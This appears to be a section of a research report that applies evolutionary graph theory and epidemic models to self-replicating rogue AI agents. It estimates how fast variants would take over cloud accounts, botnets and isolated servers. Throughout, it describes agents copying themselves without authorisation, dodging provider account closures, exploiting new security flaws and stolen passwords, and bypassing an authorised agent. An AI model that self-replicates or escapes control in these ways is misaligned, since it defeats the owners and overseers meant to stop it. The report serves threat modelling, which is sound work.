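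Strong amplifiers, which make takeover almost certain in very large populations, seemed to need far more time. Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and strong amplifiers of natural selection*, prove that some delay is unavoidable. For few variants to fail, a large share of hosts must be cold, meaning that their occupants are rarely replaced. Otherwise, residents would overwrite many new variants before they could copy themselves even once. But the variant must later take over those cold hosts too. Halving the chance of failure roughly halves the maximum temperature of these hosts, so replacing their occupants takes about twice as long.

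The delay can still be very small relative to N. The same paper describes a selection reactor, which has a well-mixed hub of many hosts and a larger number of separate leaves. An agent on a leaf usually replaces itself and occasionally sends a copy to the hub, while agents in the hub mostly replace each other and occasionally send a copy to a leaf. A variant on a leaf lasts long enough to send many copies to the hub. Tkadlec and colleagues shift the hub's size and the migration rates slowly as N grows, which makes takeover almost certain while the time it takes grows only slightly faster than log N generations.

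The delay is still large at 10,000 hosts. With 1,000 hosts in the hub, 9,000 leaves and 1% of copies crossing between hub and leaves, a rough calculation for r = 1.1 gives a 36% chance of takeover and a takeover time of about 13,000 generations.

### How often takeovers follow one another

To weigh better odds against a slower takeover, Tkadlec and colleagues add the wait for a successful variant to the time it then takes to spread, following a measure that Frean, Rainey and Traulsen proposed in 2013. If each copy turns into an advantageous variant with probability μ per generation, the average interval between takeovers is

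1 / (Nμρ) + T,

where ρ is the chance of takeover and T is the number of generations it lasts. The rate of successive takeovers is 1 divided by this interval.

| Network of 10,000 hosts, r = 1.1 | Odds | Generations per takeover | Interval if a variant appears every 100 generations | Interval if one appears every 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 9.1% | 184 | 1,300 | 110,000 |
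| 1,000 hubs | 14.4% | 840 | 1,500 | 70,000 |
| 100 hubs | 17.0% | 9,100 | 9,700 | 68,000 |
| Selection reactor | 36% | 13,000 | 13,300 | 41,000 |
| Star | 17.4% | 920,000 | 920,000 | 980,000 |

The well-mixed population evolves fastest when variants appear often, and the reactor evolves fastest when they appear rarely. The star evolves slowest in both cases. It would overtake the well-mixed population only if a variant appeared less than once in about 180,000 generations, which is about 20 years if a generation lasts an hour.

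A star performs better in small populations because its slowdown is proportional to N. For 100 hosts and r = 1.1, Tkadlec and colleagues found that the well-mixed population had the highest rate if more than one copy in 1,000 changed per generation, and that the star had the highest rate if fewer than three in a million did. Networks with several hubs were best between these two thresholds.

All of these figures assume that a new variant is equally likely to start at any node. For variants that arise during copying, Tkadlec and colleagues restored the star's takeover odds in a many-hub network by adding self-loops to the leaves. Takeover time still grew only slightly faster with population size than in a well-mixed population.

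### When variants block each other

The formula for the interval also assumes that one takeover ends before the next successful variant appears. This is far from true on a star. If a variant appears every 100 generations, about 9,200 arise during a single takeover, and about 1,600 of them would have succeeded on their own. These variants compete for the same hosts, which biologists call clonal interference. Two improvements that arise in different lines can end up in the same agent only if one line also makes the other's change or the agents exchange code.

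When variants arise this often, the rate of evolution depends more on takeover time than on the odds of takeover. A slow amplifier therefore speeds up evolution only if variants are very rare, while a fast one such as the selection reactor does so over a wider range of mutation rates.

Variants that spread as waves interfere with each other differently. Two variants that arise in distant clusters can each replace the residents around them until their waves meet. If both copy equally fast, neither can push the other back except by drift, so the residents are gone but the population remains a patchwork of the two variants, and neither has taken over. If one has r = 1.2 and the other r = 1.1, the faster one keeps advancing, but its advantage falls from 20% over the residents to 9% over the other variant. With the migration pattern that gave a wave speed of 0.2 for r = 1.1, the faster variant's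 wave slows from 0.28 to 0.19 clusters a generation.

Whether a second variant appears in time depends on the length of the line. Suppose a variant starts at one end of a line of L clusters and its wave moves at v clusters a generation. The wave needs L/v generations to reach the other end, and an average cluster remains resident for half that time. If successful variants arise at a rate λ per cluster per generation, the expected number of rivals is

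λ × L × L / (2v) = λL² / (2v).

With 100 hosts per cluster, one change per million copies and a 9.1% chance of success, λ is 100 × 0.000001 × 0.091, or 0.0000091. For v = 0.2 and 100 clusters, the formula gives an expected 0.23 rivals, so the first variant usually takes over the whole line. The expected number of rivals reaches one at about 210 clusters, and on much longer lines several separate origins are likely.

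Rare migration shortens this distance. At m = 0.001, the variant needs about 266 generations per cluster, the expected number of rivals on 100 clusters rises to 12, and separate origins become likely beyond about 29 clusters. If the same migrants went to random clusters, a takeover would last about 1,000 generations, and the expected number of rivals would be about 0.5.

Interference also limits how much a larger population speeds up evolution. A line of 10,000 clusters with v = 0.2 produces a successful variant somewhere every 11 generations. But each variant's wave covers only about 210 clusters before it meets another, which takes about 1,000 generations, so any one cluster gains an improvement only about once every 1,000 generations. Making the line longer does not change this interval. Doubling the rate at which variants arise makes improvements only about 40% more frequent, because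 more waves collide.

*Competing islands limit the rate of adaptation in structured populations* (2013) analyses the same problem for clusters instead of waves. It derives formulas for the rate of adaptation on two islands of equal size when migration is much rarer or much more frequent than mutation, and uses simulations to check rules of thumb for more than two islands.

Weaker interference may also be why Chakraborty and colleagues' bacteria adapted faster in small stars.

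### Average fitness in the long run

Many changes would make agents slower, and some of these harmful variants take over by chance. If helpful and harmful changes keep arising, average fitness levels off where gains and losses balance, a state called mutation–selection balance. Max Planck Society's *Which Population Structures Maximize Evolutionary Fitness?* reports that Nikhil Sharma and Arne Traulsen found the highest average fitness in suppressors of fixation, which make takeover less likely for every kind of variant. This is unexpected because amplifiers favour helpful variants and hold back harmful ones, so they seem likely to do best.

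For example, suppose there are ten hosts and only two possible types of agent, one of which copies 10% faster than the other. Each type is equally likely to change into the other, and these changes are so rare that one type normally occupies all ten hosts.

| Network of ten hosts | Odds for a faster variant | Odds for a slower variant | Share of time with the faster type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 14.8% | 6.3% | 70% |
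| Star, changes made while running | 18.2% | 4.5% | 80% |
| Star, changes made while copying | 4.1% | 1.0% | 81% |

The last star, the suppressor of fixation, makes takeover less likely for both faster and slower variants, but reduces the chance more for slower ones. On this star, a faster variant is 4.3 times as likely to take over as a slower one, compared with 2.4 times in the well-mixed population.

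The drawback of the star with changes made while copying is a slow start. If all ten hosts begin with the slower type, the wait for the first successful improvement is 3.6 times as long as in the well-mixed population. The long-run benefit becomes tiny in large populations. Among 10,000 agents, a type that copies 10% slower practically never takes over on any of the three networks. The choice of network affects the balance only when the difference in speed is around 0.01%.

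The ranking can hold even when changes are frequent. *Self-loops in evolutionary graph theory* finds that a star where changes occur during copying then maintains a higher average fitness than a star with self-loops, which is an amplifier. The reason is not yet clear.

*Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* points out that a new variant's starting place depends on whether the parent or the offspring moves. For agents, this could decide which kind of star they form. If an agent moves its unmodified self to the new host and leaves the modified version behind, the variant starts on the host that did the copying. Every host is then equally likely to produce a variant, and a faster variant's chance of taking over the ten-host star rises from 4.1% to 18.2%.

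*Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?* considers a different long-run effect of suppressors of selection on mutations in the body. If most mutations are harmful, a suppressor can accumulate them faster than a well-mixed population does. Suppose one change in ten makes an agent 10% faster and the other nine make it 10% slower. In a well-mixed population of 100, about 0.9% of all changes take over, and nearly all of those are helpful. On a network of 100 hosts with a single source, 1% take over, and nine out of ten of those are harmful.

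### Crossing a fitness valley

Some improvements need two changes, the first of which is harmful on its own. For example, an agent might have to adopt a slower file format before it could use a much faster copying tool. Biologists call the dip in fitness between the old type and the improved one a fitness valley. Small clusters can help a population cross it, because drift is stronger in them and a slower variant can take over one cluster without spreading through the whole population.

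Suppose the first change reduces copying speed by 5%, both changes together increase it by 10%, and each change occurs in one copy per million per generation. In a well-mixed population of 10,000, the crossing works as follows:

1. The first change appears every 100 generations. Its descendants run for a combined total of about 20 generations before they die out.
2. The chance that one of them makes the second change in that time is about 20 in a million.
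3. The improved agent then has a 9.1% chance of taking over.

A successful crossing therefore happens about once in 55 million generations.

If the population is instead divided into 1,000 clusters of ten, with m = 0.0001 and migrants going to random clusters, the first change has a 7.9% chance of taking over its own cluster. It can then stay there for thousands of generations until migrants of the resident type replace it. On average, the descendants of each first change run for a combined total of about 16,000 generations instead of 20. The wait for a successful improved agent falls to about 60,000 generations, and its spread through the other clusters takes roughly another 140,000. The whole crossing is still more than 200 times as fast as in the well-mixed population.

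This benefit depends on very small clusters. With 100 clusters of 100, the first change has a 0.03% chance of taking over its cluster, and the wait is about ten million generations. Division also slows the spread of ordinary improvements. A variant that gains 10% from a single change takes about 140,000 generations to spread through the clusters of ten, compared with 184 in a well-mixed population.

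Occasional long-range copying was beneficial in Cicala and colleagues' experiment, which fits this trade-off, although they did not test for valleys. Agents that plan their own changes might not need drift, because they could make both changes before starting the new copy.

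## When a divided population favours wider spread or restraint

Division can also let a slower copier win even if it has no separate useful change. The slower copier may be at the edge of an expanding population, reach hosts that the residents cannot, or belong to a cluster that survives longer because its members copy slowly.

### Founders at an advancing front

While a population spreads into empty hosts, the copies at its edge leave most of the descendants, because copies further back have few empty hosts within reach. A variant that happens to be at the edge can therefore reach large numbers without copying any faster, which biologists call gene surfing. But a variant spreading through occupied hosts needs an advantage to keep advancing.

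Suppose clusters of 100 hosts form a line, and each full cluster opens the next by sending out a single copy, as when one agent opens a new account. One copy in the newest cluster turns into a variant that copies itself 10% more slowly. The chance that this copy founds the next cluster is 0.9 / (0.9 + 99), or 0.9%. If it does, the next cluster and every later one will contain only the variant. In a well-mixed population of 10,000, the same variant would practically never take over.

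More founders weaken this effect but do not remove it. If each cluster starts with ten copies drawn at random from the previous one, a variant that makes up 5% of that previous cluster has a 60% chance of being left out of the next. In the other 40% of cases, its share at least doubles.

If copies evict each other, the residents behind the front can retake the lost clusters, but only slowly. A smooth wave moves at a speed proportional to the square root of its growth rate. The slower variant grows by about 0.9 per generation in empty hosts, while the residents gain on it by only 0.1 per generation, so the front moves about three times as fast as the residents' wave behind it. By the time the variant has filled 90 clusters, the residents have retaken about 30. They catch up only when the empty hosts run out. If copies leave occupied hosts alone, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, the residents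 never catch up.

Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2007) showed surfing in bacteria in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*. They mixed two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein, put a drop of about a million cells on a plate of nutrient jelly, and photographed the colony for four days. The area under the original drop stayed finely speckled with both colours. Outside it, the colours separated into wedges, and a few large wedges of a single colour reached the edge. Cells from the wedges grew no faster or slower than the original strain, so the pattern was due to chance.

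Chance mattered despite the million founders, because only cells in a thin layer at the edge contribute to further growth. Hallatschek and colleagues estimated the layer's width at 70 micrometres, the distance that the edge advanced while a cell doubled. *Mechanisms driving spatial distribution of residents in colony biofilms* gives a smaller estimate of 30 micrometres for *E. coli*. In a colony that started with 95% of one colour and 5% of the other, two patches of the rarer strain still grew into wedges that reached the edge.

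A wedge loses out to its neighbours when its two boundaries meet, because its cells lose contact with the edge and no longer contribute to the expansion. Hallatschek and colleagues traced 92 boundaries in 12 colonies and found that they wandered more than an ordinary random walk. A boundary ten times as long strayed about 4.5 times as far, whereas a random walk would stray 3.2 times as far.

On a straight front of fixed length, boundaries between colours would keep meeting until one colour held the whole front. The edge of a round colony gets longer as it grows, which carries the boundaries apart, so several wedges survive. *Life at the front of an expanding population* (2008) reaches the same conclusion from a mathematical model. The number of surviving wedges depends more on the size of the starting area than on the number of founders, but even the effect of size is weak. By Hallatschek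 and colleagues' formula, doubling the radius of the drop would increase the number of wedges by about 27%.

A population of agents could resemble either case. If each cluster opens only one new cluster, the front stays narrow and a single type soon takes it over. If each opens two, the front doubles at every step, and several early types can each keep a branch. In both cases, a large share of the final population could carry a change that did not help agents spread. An investigator who found the same odd setting on thousands of machines could not conclude from its frequency alone that the setting made agents copy faster.

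### Variants that reach more hosts

Surfing depends on luck, but a variant can also gain a lasting advantage by sending its copies to more places. *Natural selection of mutants that modify population structure* (Tkadlec, Kaveh and colleagues, 2021) studies this advantage on its own. The variant copies as fast as the resident (r = 1), but each type spreads along its own graph of links between the same hosts. If the two graphs are identical, the variant has the usual neutral chance of takeover, which is 0.01% for 10,000 hosts.

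On rings and grids, a few extra links per host make a large difference. The table combines the results for large populations with effective fitness, Tkadlec and colleagues' term for the value of r that would give the same odds in a well-mixed population.

| Layout | Links per host for the variant | Links per host for the resident | Odds of takeover | Effective fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 4 | 2 | 16% | 1.19 |
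| Ring | 6 | 2 | 17% | 1.20 |
| Ring | 6 | 4 | 9% | 1.10 |
| Grid | 8 | 4 | 5.7% | 1.06 |
| Grid | 6 | 4 | 2.9% | 1.03 |

If a variant has fewer links than the resident, its chance of taking over shrinks exponentially as the population grows, as a slower copier's does. For example, a variant with four links on a grid where residents have eight has an effective fitness of 0.92.

The first row shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose the variant holds an unbroken stretch of a ring and can copy up to two hosts away, while residents can copy only to the next host. At each end of the stretch:

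1. The last two variant copies each send a quarter of their offspring to the nearest resident's host, which makes half a copy per generation.
2. The resident there sends half its offspring back, so these two flows cancel.
3. The last variant copy also sends a quarter of its offspring to the second resident's host. The residents have no link that would let them do the same.

The variant therefore gains three hosts at the ends for every two it loses. But its effective fitness is below 1.5 because a copy that jumps over a resident has residents on both sides and is more likely to disappear.

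When the graph is dense, the number of links a variant can use is a poor guide to its chance of takeover. Tkadlec and colleagues considered residents that live in two large groups, where each host has only one link to the other group, and a variant that can copy to any host. The variant's chance of takeover is only about 1.4/N, where N is the number of hosts, or 0.014% for 10,000 hosts. It has no more room to spread inside its own group than the residents do, and copies that reach the other group face the same competition there.

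Adding links to the variant's graph can even lower its odds slightly, as happens on some graphs of six hosts. A variant can also be at a disadvantage if it has as many links as the residents but in different places. If ten variant copies form a stretch on their own ring, only the two at the ends can gain a host. If the residents follow another ring on which no two of these copies are neighbours, residents can attack all ten. The variant is then ten times as likely to lose a host as to gain one. An agent that found a new set of stolen passwords and lost access to the old ones could be in this position.

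Wider spread helps a variant most when it avoids a bottleneck. Suppose 10,000 residents form a star, in which each leaf connects only to the hub. A variant on a leaf that can copy to any host gains a new host about every generation, while the hub replaces a given leaf's occupant only about once in 10,000 generations. Tkadlec and colleagues note that such a variant's chance of takeover approaches 1 as the star grows. An agent that found a way to start machines without going through the account's one authorised agent would have the same kind of advantage.

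Movement that all types share gives none of them this advantage. In *Effects of motion in structured populations* (Krieger, McAvoy and Nowak, 2017), individuals on a ring swap places between reproductive steps, whatever their type. If new copies evict old ones, the swaps speed up the process without changing a faster copier's odds of taking over. If copies fill vacancies, the swaps bring those odds closer to a neutral copier's. This is because they break up groups of the variant, and an isolated copy dies out as soon as its host falls vacant. Tkadlec and colleagues also cite models in which an invader moves around at random instead of sending its offspring further. In these models, more movement usually lowers the invader's odds. An agent that often moved itself to a new machine would therefore not gain in the same way as one that installed its offspring on more machines.

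### Hosts that residents cannot enter

A variant might also learn to enter a kind of machine that no resident can use, for example by finding a new security flaw. These hosts would be empty, and no resident could evict the variant from them. Suppose that such hosts make up a share ε of all those the variant can reach, that the variant copies no faster than the residents, that machines never fail, and that the resident population is large and well mixed.

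In each generation, a lone variant copy makes one offspring on average and faces one eviction. Its offspring lands on a new kind of host with probability ε, which makes the variant's survival certain. Otherwise, the offspring lands on an ordinary host and runs the same risks as its parent. If q is the chance that the descendants of a copy on an ordinary host all die out before one reaches safety, then

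2q = 1 + (1 − ε)q², which gives q = 1 / (1 + √ε).

For ε = 1%, the variant has a 9.1% chance of survival, the same as a variant that copies 10% faster everywhere. For ε = 10%, the chance is 24%. Even one safe host among 10,000 ordinary ones raises the chance of survival from 0.01% to about 1%.

If the variant survives, it eventually takes over, because residents can never clear it from the safe hosts, which keep sending out variant copies. But the takeover slows once the variant has filled the new hosts, because copies it sends there only replace other variant copies, and its early advantage fades. With 10,000 ordinary hosts and about 100 new ones, the variant would hold roughly half the ordinary hosts 100 generations later and 90% after 900 generations. A variant that copies 10% faster completes its takeover in about 184 generations.

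Reach can also preserve a variant that copies more slowly. With r = 0.9 and ε = 1%, the variant has a 5.4% chance of reaching the new hosts. It then fills them but settles at only about 8% of the ordinary hosts, where the faster residents keep displacing it. If there were as many new hosts as ordinary ones, it would hold about 82% of the ordinary hosts as well. The number of new hosts can therefore determine which type is more common, even though copying speed alone would always favour the resident.

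The calculation treats the new hosts as permanently safe. If owners repaired the flaw, or if machines there often became vacant, the variant would lose its refuge. Every copy in the new territory would also descend from the first one to enter, and would inherit any harmful change that first copy carried.

### Sorting at the front

An expansion also separates types by how far they spread. Those that travel furthest arrive first in new territory, so the next generation at the front descends mainly from them. This repeats with every advance, and the front speeds up.

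The ecologist Ben Phillips and colleagues measured this in cane toads, which people released in Australia in 1935. In 2006, they reported that the invasion front had sped up from roughly 10 kilometres a year to more than 50. Toads with longer legs moved faster and reached new areas first, and toads at the front had longer legs than those in long-established populations. Microbes can become sorted too. *Differential interaction forces govern bacterial sorting in early biofilms* describes gonorrhoea bacteria with different numbers of pili, the hair-like fibres that the cells use to pull on each other. In growing colonies, the bacteria with the fewest pili ended up at the front.

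Under the formula for smooth waves, an agent variant that copies 10% more slowly than the residents but has twice their diffusion coefficient D would spread √(0.9 × 2) = 1.34 times as fast. It would reach most empty clusters first and keep its lead as long as there were empty clusters ahead, but it would lose to the residents in any cluster where both types competed for occupied hosts.

Selection does not always favour long-distance spread in the long run. In *The evolution of parasite dispersal, transmission, and virulence in spatial host populations*, Kamo and Boots (2006) modelled parasites in which the share of offspring spreading over long distances could evolve, and it settled at an intermediate level. In *The role of spatial heterogeneity in the evolution of local and global...*, a virus that spreads only locally can, under some conditions, resist invasion by types that spread further.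 Infected cells in that model can be infected again as soon as they recover, so local spread does less to deplete the supply of nearby cells to infect.

### When fast copying destroys its own cluster

Fast copying can use up whatever a cluster depends on. Agents in a cloud account might spend its credit in days, or cause so much traffic that the provider closes the account. Within the account, faster copiers still take hosts from slower ones. But an account full of slow copiers lasts longer, which gives its agents more time to send copies elsewhere.

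In 2006, the biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested this conflict with *E. coli* and T4, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) that kills it. They distributed bacteria and phages unevenly over two 96-well plates, which gave them 192 clusters. At regular intervals, a robot transferred samples to fresh plates and moved some of the contents from well to well. Migrants could move only between neighbouring wells in one treatment, and between any wells on the plates in the other.

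Two kinds of phage evolved, which Kerr and colleagues called rapacious and prudent. Rapacious phages displaced prudent ones when both competed for the same bacteria, but prudent phages produced more offspring when they were alone in a well. Prudent phages dominated when migration was restricted to neighbouring wells, and rapacious phages evolved when it was unrestricted. Because only the pattern of migration differed, the experiment is strong evidence that population structure can change which type wins, at least in this system.

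Members of the same group later reported in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens...* (Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues, 2010) that mutations at a single site in the phage's genome, rI, make it rapacious. These mutations were more common under unrestricted migration. Mike Boots and Michael Mealor had found a similar result in 2007 with a virus of insect larvae. The virus evolved the lowest infectivity in the stiffest food, where the larvae could move least.

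Wild, Gardner and West (2009) show that selection can favour restraint in individual parasites once their effects on relatives count, so prudent phages did not need to act for the good of their group. Most offspring that stay nearby compete with their parent and its other descendants, so extra local offspring are worth little. Offspring that leave are worth more because they may reach places with few or no parasites. The same reasoning would apply to AI agents that inherited different copying speeds, even if they neither planned nor recognised restraint.

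### Fast and restrained agents in closing accounts

To see how much migration fast copiers need, suppose agents occupy many accounts, each with 100 hosts. Restrained agents copy at the ordinary rate, and the provider closes each of their accounts once in 1,000 generations on average. Fast agents copy 10% faster, but the provider notices them sooner and closes each of their accounts once in 250 generations on average. Copies migrate at rate m to random accounts, which may be full or empty.

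1. A restrained account sends out 100m copies per generation, and a fast one sends out 110m.
2. A copy that arrives in an empty account fills it, so fast accounts found new ones at a rate up to 10m higher than restrained accounts do.
3. A fast copy that arrives in a restrained account has a 9.1% chance of taking it over. Each fast account could therefore convert up to 110m × 0.091 = 10m restrained accounts per generation. Conversions in the other direction practically never happen.
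4. Taken together, these two gains make fast accounts grow by 10m per generation relative to restrained ones, whatever the mixture of empty, fast and restrained accounts.
5. Closures reduce fast accounts by 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003 per generation relative to restrained ones.

Fast copying therefore wins if 10m exceeds 0.003, that is, if m exceeds 0.0003. At that rate, an account of 100 hosts sends out one copy about every 33 generations. The last two columns of the table give the share of accounts each type would keep full if it were the only one in the population.

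| Migration rate m | Type that wins | Full accounts, restrained type alone | Full accounts, fast type alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | Restrained | 67% | None; it dies out |
| 0.0001 | Restrained | 90% | 64% |
| 0.0003 | Neither has an advantage | 97% | 88% |
| 0.001 | Fast | 99% | 96% |

At m = 0.001, fast accounts rise from 1% to 99% of all full accounts in about 1,300 generations, and the population ends up smaller than before. At m = 0.0001, restrained accounts rise from 1% to 99% in about 4,600 generations. Some fast variants persist because new ones keep arising inside restrained accounts. If one copy per million turns fast in each generation, about 0.5% of full accounts are fast at any time.

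In clusters of N hosts with migration rate m, a fast-copying type with advantage s wins if N × m × s exceeds the extra rate at which its clusters close. Larger clusters help fast copiers because they send out more migrants. Restraint can win only if the extra closures fall on the clusters that cause them. If the provider reacts to suspicious traffic by closing fast and restrained accounts at the same rate, restraint brings no benefit and the fast type wins at any migration rate that keeps the population alive.

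The result also depends on whether copies evict others from occupied hosts. If they don't, fast copies gain only in empty accounts, and their advantage is 10m multiplied by the share of accounts that are empty. At m = 0.001, they gain ground while more than 30% of accounts are empty and lose ground once fewer are. In the long run, restrained copies win at every migration rate at which they can survive. *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics* describes a similar change in viruses. Aggressive types can win early in an epidemic but lose their advantage as uninfected organisms become scarce. The traits that spread fastest in the first weeks of an outbreak of agents might therefore differ from those that dominate later.

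### Conditions for restraint

Selection can favour restraint even without clusters that have fixed boundaries. In many models, parasites spread between neighbours on a grid or network, and a fast-spreading type surrounds itself with organisms that are already infected, which biologists call self-shading. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* reviews the theory and finds broad agreement that parasites evolve to be less harmful when movement is restricted and more harmful as connectivity increases.

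The disadvantage of fast spread can take a long time to appear. *Dynamics and genealogy of strains in spatially extended host pathogen models* describes a model in which highly transmissible mutants keep arising and grow rapidly for many generations. They then run out of uninfected organisms nearby and die out before they can dominate, so strains of intermediate transmissibility remain the most common.

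Even in a well-mixed population, the fastest spreader does not always win. Classical theory assumes that a parasite can spread faster only by killing its victim sooner or provoking a faster recovery, and predicts that the winner is the one that spreads most over a whole infection. *Are parasites "prudent" in space?* (Lion and Boots, 2010) uses an example in which transmission is proportional to ln(1 + e), where e measures how heavily the parasite exploits its victim, and the victim's death rate is 1 + e. Total spread over an infection is proportional to the ratio of the two, which is highest at e = 1.72. Raising e to 5 would increase the transmission rate by 79% but shorten the average infection by 55%. A divided population favours restraint in the stricter sense if it moves e below that well-mixed optimum.

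Lion and Boots find that it does so only under certain conditions, which depend on what happens after an infection ends. The last column of the table applies their models to agents.

| After the infection ends | Effect of purely local spread | Comparable case for agents |
|---|---|---|
| The organism can catch it again at once | None | The owner wipes the machine but leaves the same flaw |
| The organism stays immune for a long time | Favours restraint | The owner repairs the flaw |
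| The organism dies, and its site stays empty for a while | Favours restraint | The owner takes the machine out of service and replaces it later |

In the first case, competition with relatives reduces the benefit of faster transmission and the loss from a shorter infection by the same proportion, so the best balance between the two stays the same. In the other two, a parasite that spreads quickly leaves behind an area its descendants can't use for some time. If immunity fades quickly, or new organisms fill the empty sites at once, the outcome is the same as in the first case.

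More mixing usually restores the advantage of fast copying, but not always steadily. In 1999, Boots and Akira Sasaki modelled parasites that spread partly to neighbours and partly to organisms anywhere in the population. Lion and Boots explain that if faster transmission brings a proportional increase in deaths, parasites evolve to be steadily more harmful as the share of long-distance infections grows. Under the usual assumption that transmission rises ever more slowly as harm increases, harm peaks at an intermediate share of long-distance infections and then falls to the level of a well-mixed population. A few long-distance infections let aggressive parasites escape the areas they have exhausted. In such a case, linking isolated groups slightly could produce more aggressive types than mixing them completely.

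The shape of the network matters most when fast transmission does not harm the infected organism. Lion and Boots find that transmission then rises without limit on a random network, but stops at a moderate level on a square grid. On the grid, a parasite that spreads too fast wipes out its whole local group and disappears with it, while random links let it escape. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence* also finds that more harmful and infectious parasites evolve if local populations differ in how often their members move, how fast they reproduce, how large they can grow or how quickly they lose immunity. Because its accounts are identical, the two-type example may make restraint look easier than it would be in an uneven population.

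Finally, an agent that spreads slowly between hosts can still harm each host severely. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues used phages that killed bacteria faster when several infected the same cell, but passed to fewer new cells as a result. The experiment had 24 populations of 12 wells each and lasted about 20 phage generations. In this system, spatial structure could favour the fast killers because killing quickly also lowered their transmission. An agent that used all of a machine's processing power, and so had little left for finding new targets, could benefit from a divided population in the same way.

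## Takeover compared across cloud accounts, botnets and isolated servers

No published study appears to have applied the biological models of evolutionary graph theory or travelling waves to rogue AI agents. The closest studies don't model which hosts agents can copy themselves between. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) models two competing types of agent in a single well-mixed population. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models the growth of one type, also without population structure. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a contact network, but agents spread unsafe behaviour across it through messages rather than by copying themselves. Takeover figures for cloud accounts or botnets therefore have to combine the biological models with assumptions about how agents would spread.

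### Odds and time in each setting

The running example has 10,000 hosts, all occupied. One copy on a randomly chosen host turns into a variant with r = 1.1. New copies evict old ones, machines never fail, no second variant appears, and agents do not pass improvements to each other by message.

The table converts generations into days using two copying times. The fast one is 54 minutes, the average time per hop in the chain of four machines that Air and colleagues set up. The slow one is assumed to be a week, slightly more than Anthropic's highest estimate of 150 hours for preparing household devices to run a mid-sized model.

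| Setting | Further assumptions | Odds | Generations | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freely mixing cloud accounts | A copy can land on any host | 9.1% | 184 | 7 days | 3.5 years |
| Centrally commanded botnet, devices copy directly | A copy can land on any device; the server sends only commands | 9.1% | 184 | 7 days | 3.5 years |
| Centrally commanded botnet, one installing server | The server makes every copy and reinstalls each device once a generation on average | 0.01% | 10 | 9 hours | 10 weeks |
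| Peer-to-peer botnet | Devices accept unsigned updates from ten random contacts each | 9.1% | 210 | 8 days | 4 years |
| Isolated servers | 100 closed networks of 100 hosts, m = 0.0001, random destinations | 9.1% | 10,000 | 1 year | 190 years |

The times in the fast column are close to a lower limit, because Qwen3.6-27B, the model in that chain, succeeded in only a third of its other runs. If each copy needed three 54-minute tries, those times would triple.

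The botnet in which one server installs the agent on every device is a single-source network, so only a variant that starts on the server can take over, and its copying speed does not affect its odds of doing so. Such a variant spreads faster than in any other setting because the server overwrites all the other machines. Takeover in ten generations requires a server that can make many copies per generation. If it made only one, like every host in the Moran process, reaching all the devices would take almost 100,000 generations.

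A botnet can also combine the two layouts. Suppose devices copy directly to each other, but the server reinstalls the original program on a random 5% of them each generation. A variant with a 10% advantage then levels off at about half the devices, because reinstallation removes it as fast as it spreads. If the server reinstalls more than 10% per generation, the variant cannot spread.

In a peer-to-peer botnet where each device has ten random contacts, takeover lasts about 9/8 as long as in a well-mixed population. A copy's neighbours include its parent and its own offspring, so some new copies land on devices that already run the same variant and do not increase its share.

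When devices in a botnet have contact lists of different lengths, a variant's chance of takeover depends on where it starts. *The Moran process on a random graph* (Frieze and Pegden, 2024) covers large random networks with just enough links to stay connected, or about nine per device in a network of 10,000. It proves that, to a close approximation, the variant's chance depends only on how many links its starting host and that host's neighbours have. In a botnet with an average of ten contacts per device, a rough calculation gives a variant with r = 1.1 a 17% chance if it starts on a device with five contacts and a 5% chance if it starts on one with 20. An investigator could therefore estimate a new variant's chance by counting the contacts of its host and the host's neighbours, without mapping the whole botnet.

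**The isolated servers.** The time follows from treating each closed network as a single unit:

1. A network full of variants sends out 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 copies per generation, or one every 100 generations.
2. Each of these copies has a 9.1% chance of taking over the network it reaches. A variant network therefore converts others at a rate of 0.00091 per generation, or one about every 1,100 generations.
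3. The number of variant networks follows the same S-shaped curve as the number of copies in a well-mixed population. Going from one network to 99 takes 2 ln 100 / 0.00091, or about 10,000 generations.
4. Filling the first and last networks from within adds fewer than 200 generations.

Barton notes that splitting a takeover into these two stages is accurate if a variant fills one cluster much faster than it reaches the next. Here, a variant takes about 92 generations to fill a cluster and about 1,100 to reach the next, so the approximation should be good.

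### How the numbers change the result

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the isolated-server case, with the total kept at 10,000 hosts. Times are rounded, and the last column compares each with the time in a well-mixed population that has the same advantage.

| Change | Odds | Generations | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 10,000 | 50 times |
| m = 0.001 | 9.1% | 1,000 | 5 times |
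| m = 0.00001 | 9.1% | 100,000 | 500 times |
| 1,000 networks of ten hosts | 9.1% | 140,000 | 750 times |
| Ten networks of 1,000 hosts | 9.1% | 600 | 3 times |
| s = 0.01 | 1.0% | 100,000 | 50 times |
| s = 0.2 | 16.7% | 5,000 | 50 times |
| Copies reach only neighbouring networks on a line | 9.1% | 170,000 | 900 times |

The odds of takeover depend on the variant's advantage and hardly at all on the division into networks. For a variant that has already taken over one of several evenly linked clusters, Marrec and colleagues give a formula that depends only on the ratio between the rates at which clusters convert to the variant and back. Changing the migration rate affects both rates equally, so the ratio stays the same. The same formula holds for a ring of clusters, even if more copies travel clockwise than anticlockwise.

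The slowdown does not depend on the variant's advantage. With D networks of n hosts each, spreading between networks takes roughly

2 ln D / (n × m × s) generations,

compared with 2 ln N / s in a well-mixed population of N hosts. The advantage s cancels when one is divided by the other. What remains is mainly n × m, the number of copies that leave each network per generation. A variant with a large advantage still spreads faster than one with a small advantage, but isolation delays both by the same factor.

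The figure of 1,000 generations is less reliable at m = 0.001, the value assumed earlier for rented cloud accounts. At that value, a variant cluster converts another about every 110 generations, barely longer than the variant takes to fill a cluster, so the two stages overlap. If exchange is even more frequent and also uneven, a star of clusters suppresses selection, but Abbara and Bitbol found that it also speeds up evolution compared with a well-mixed population.

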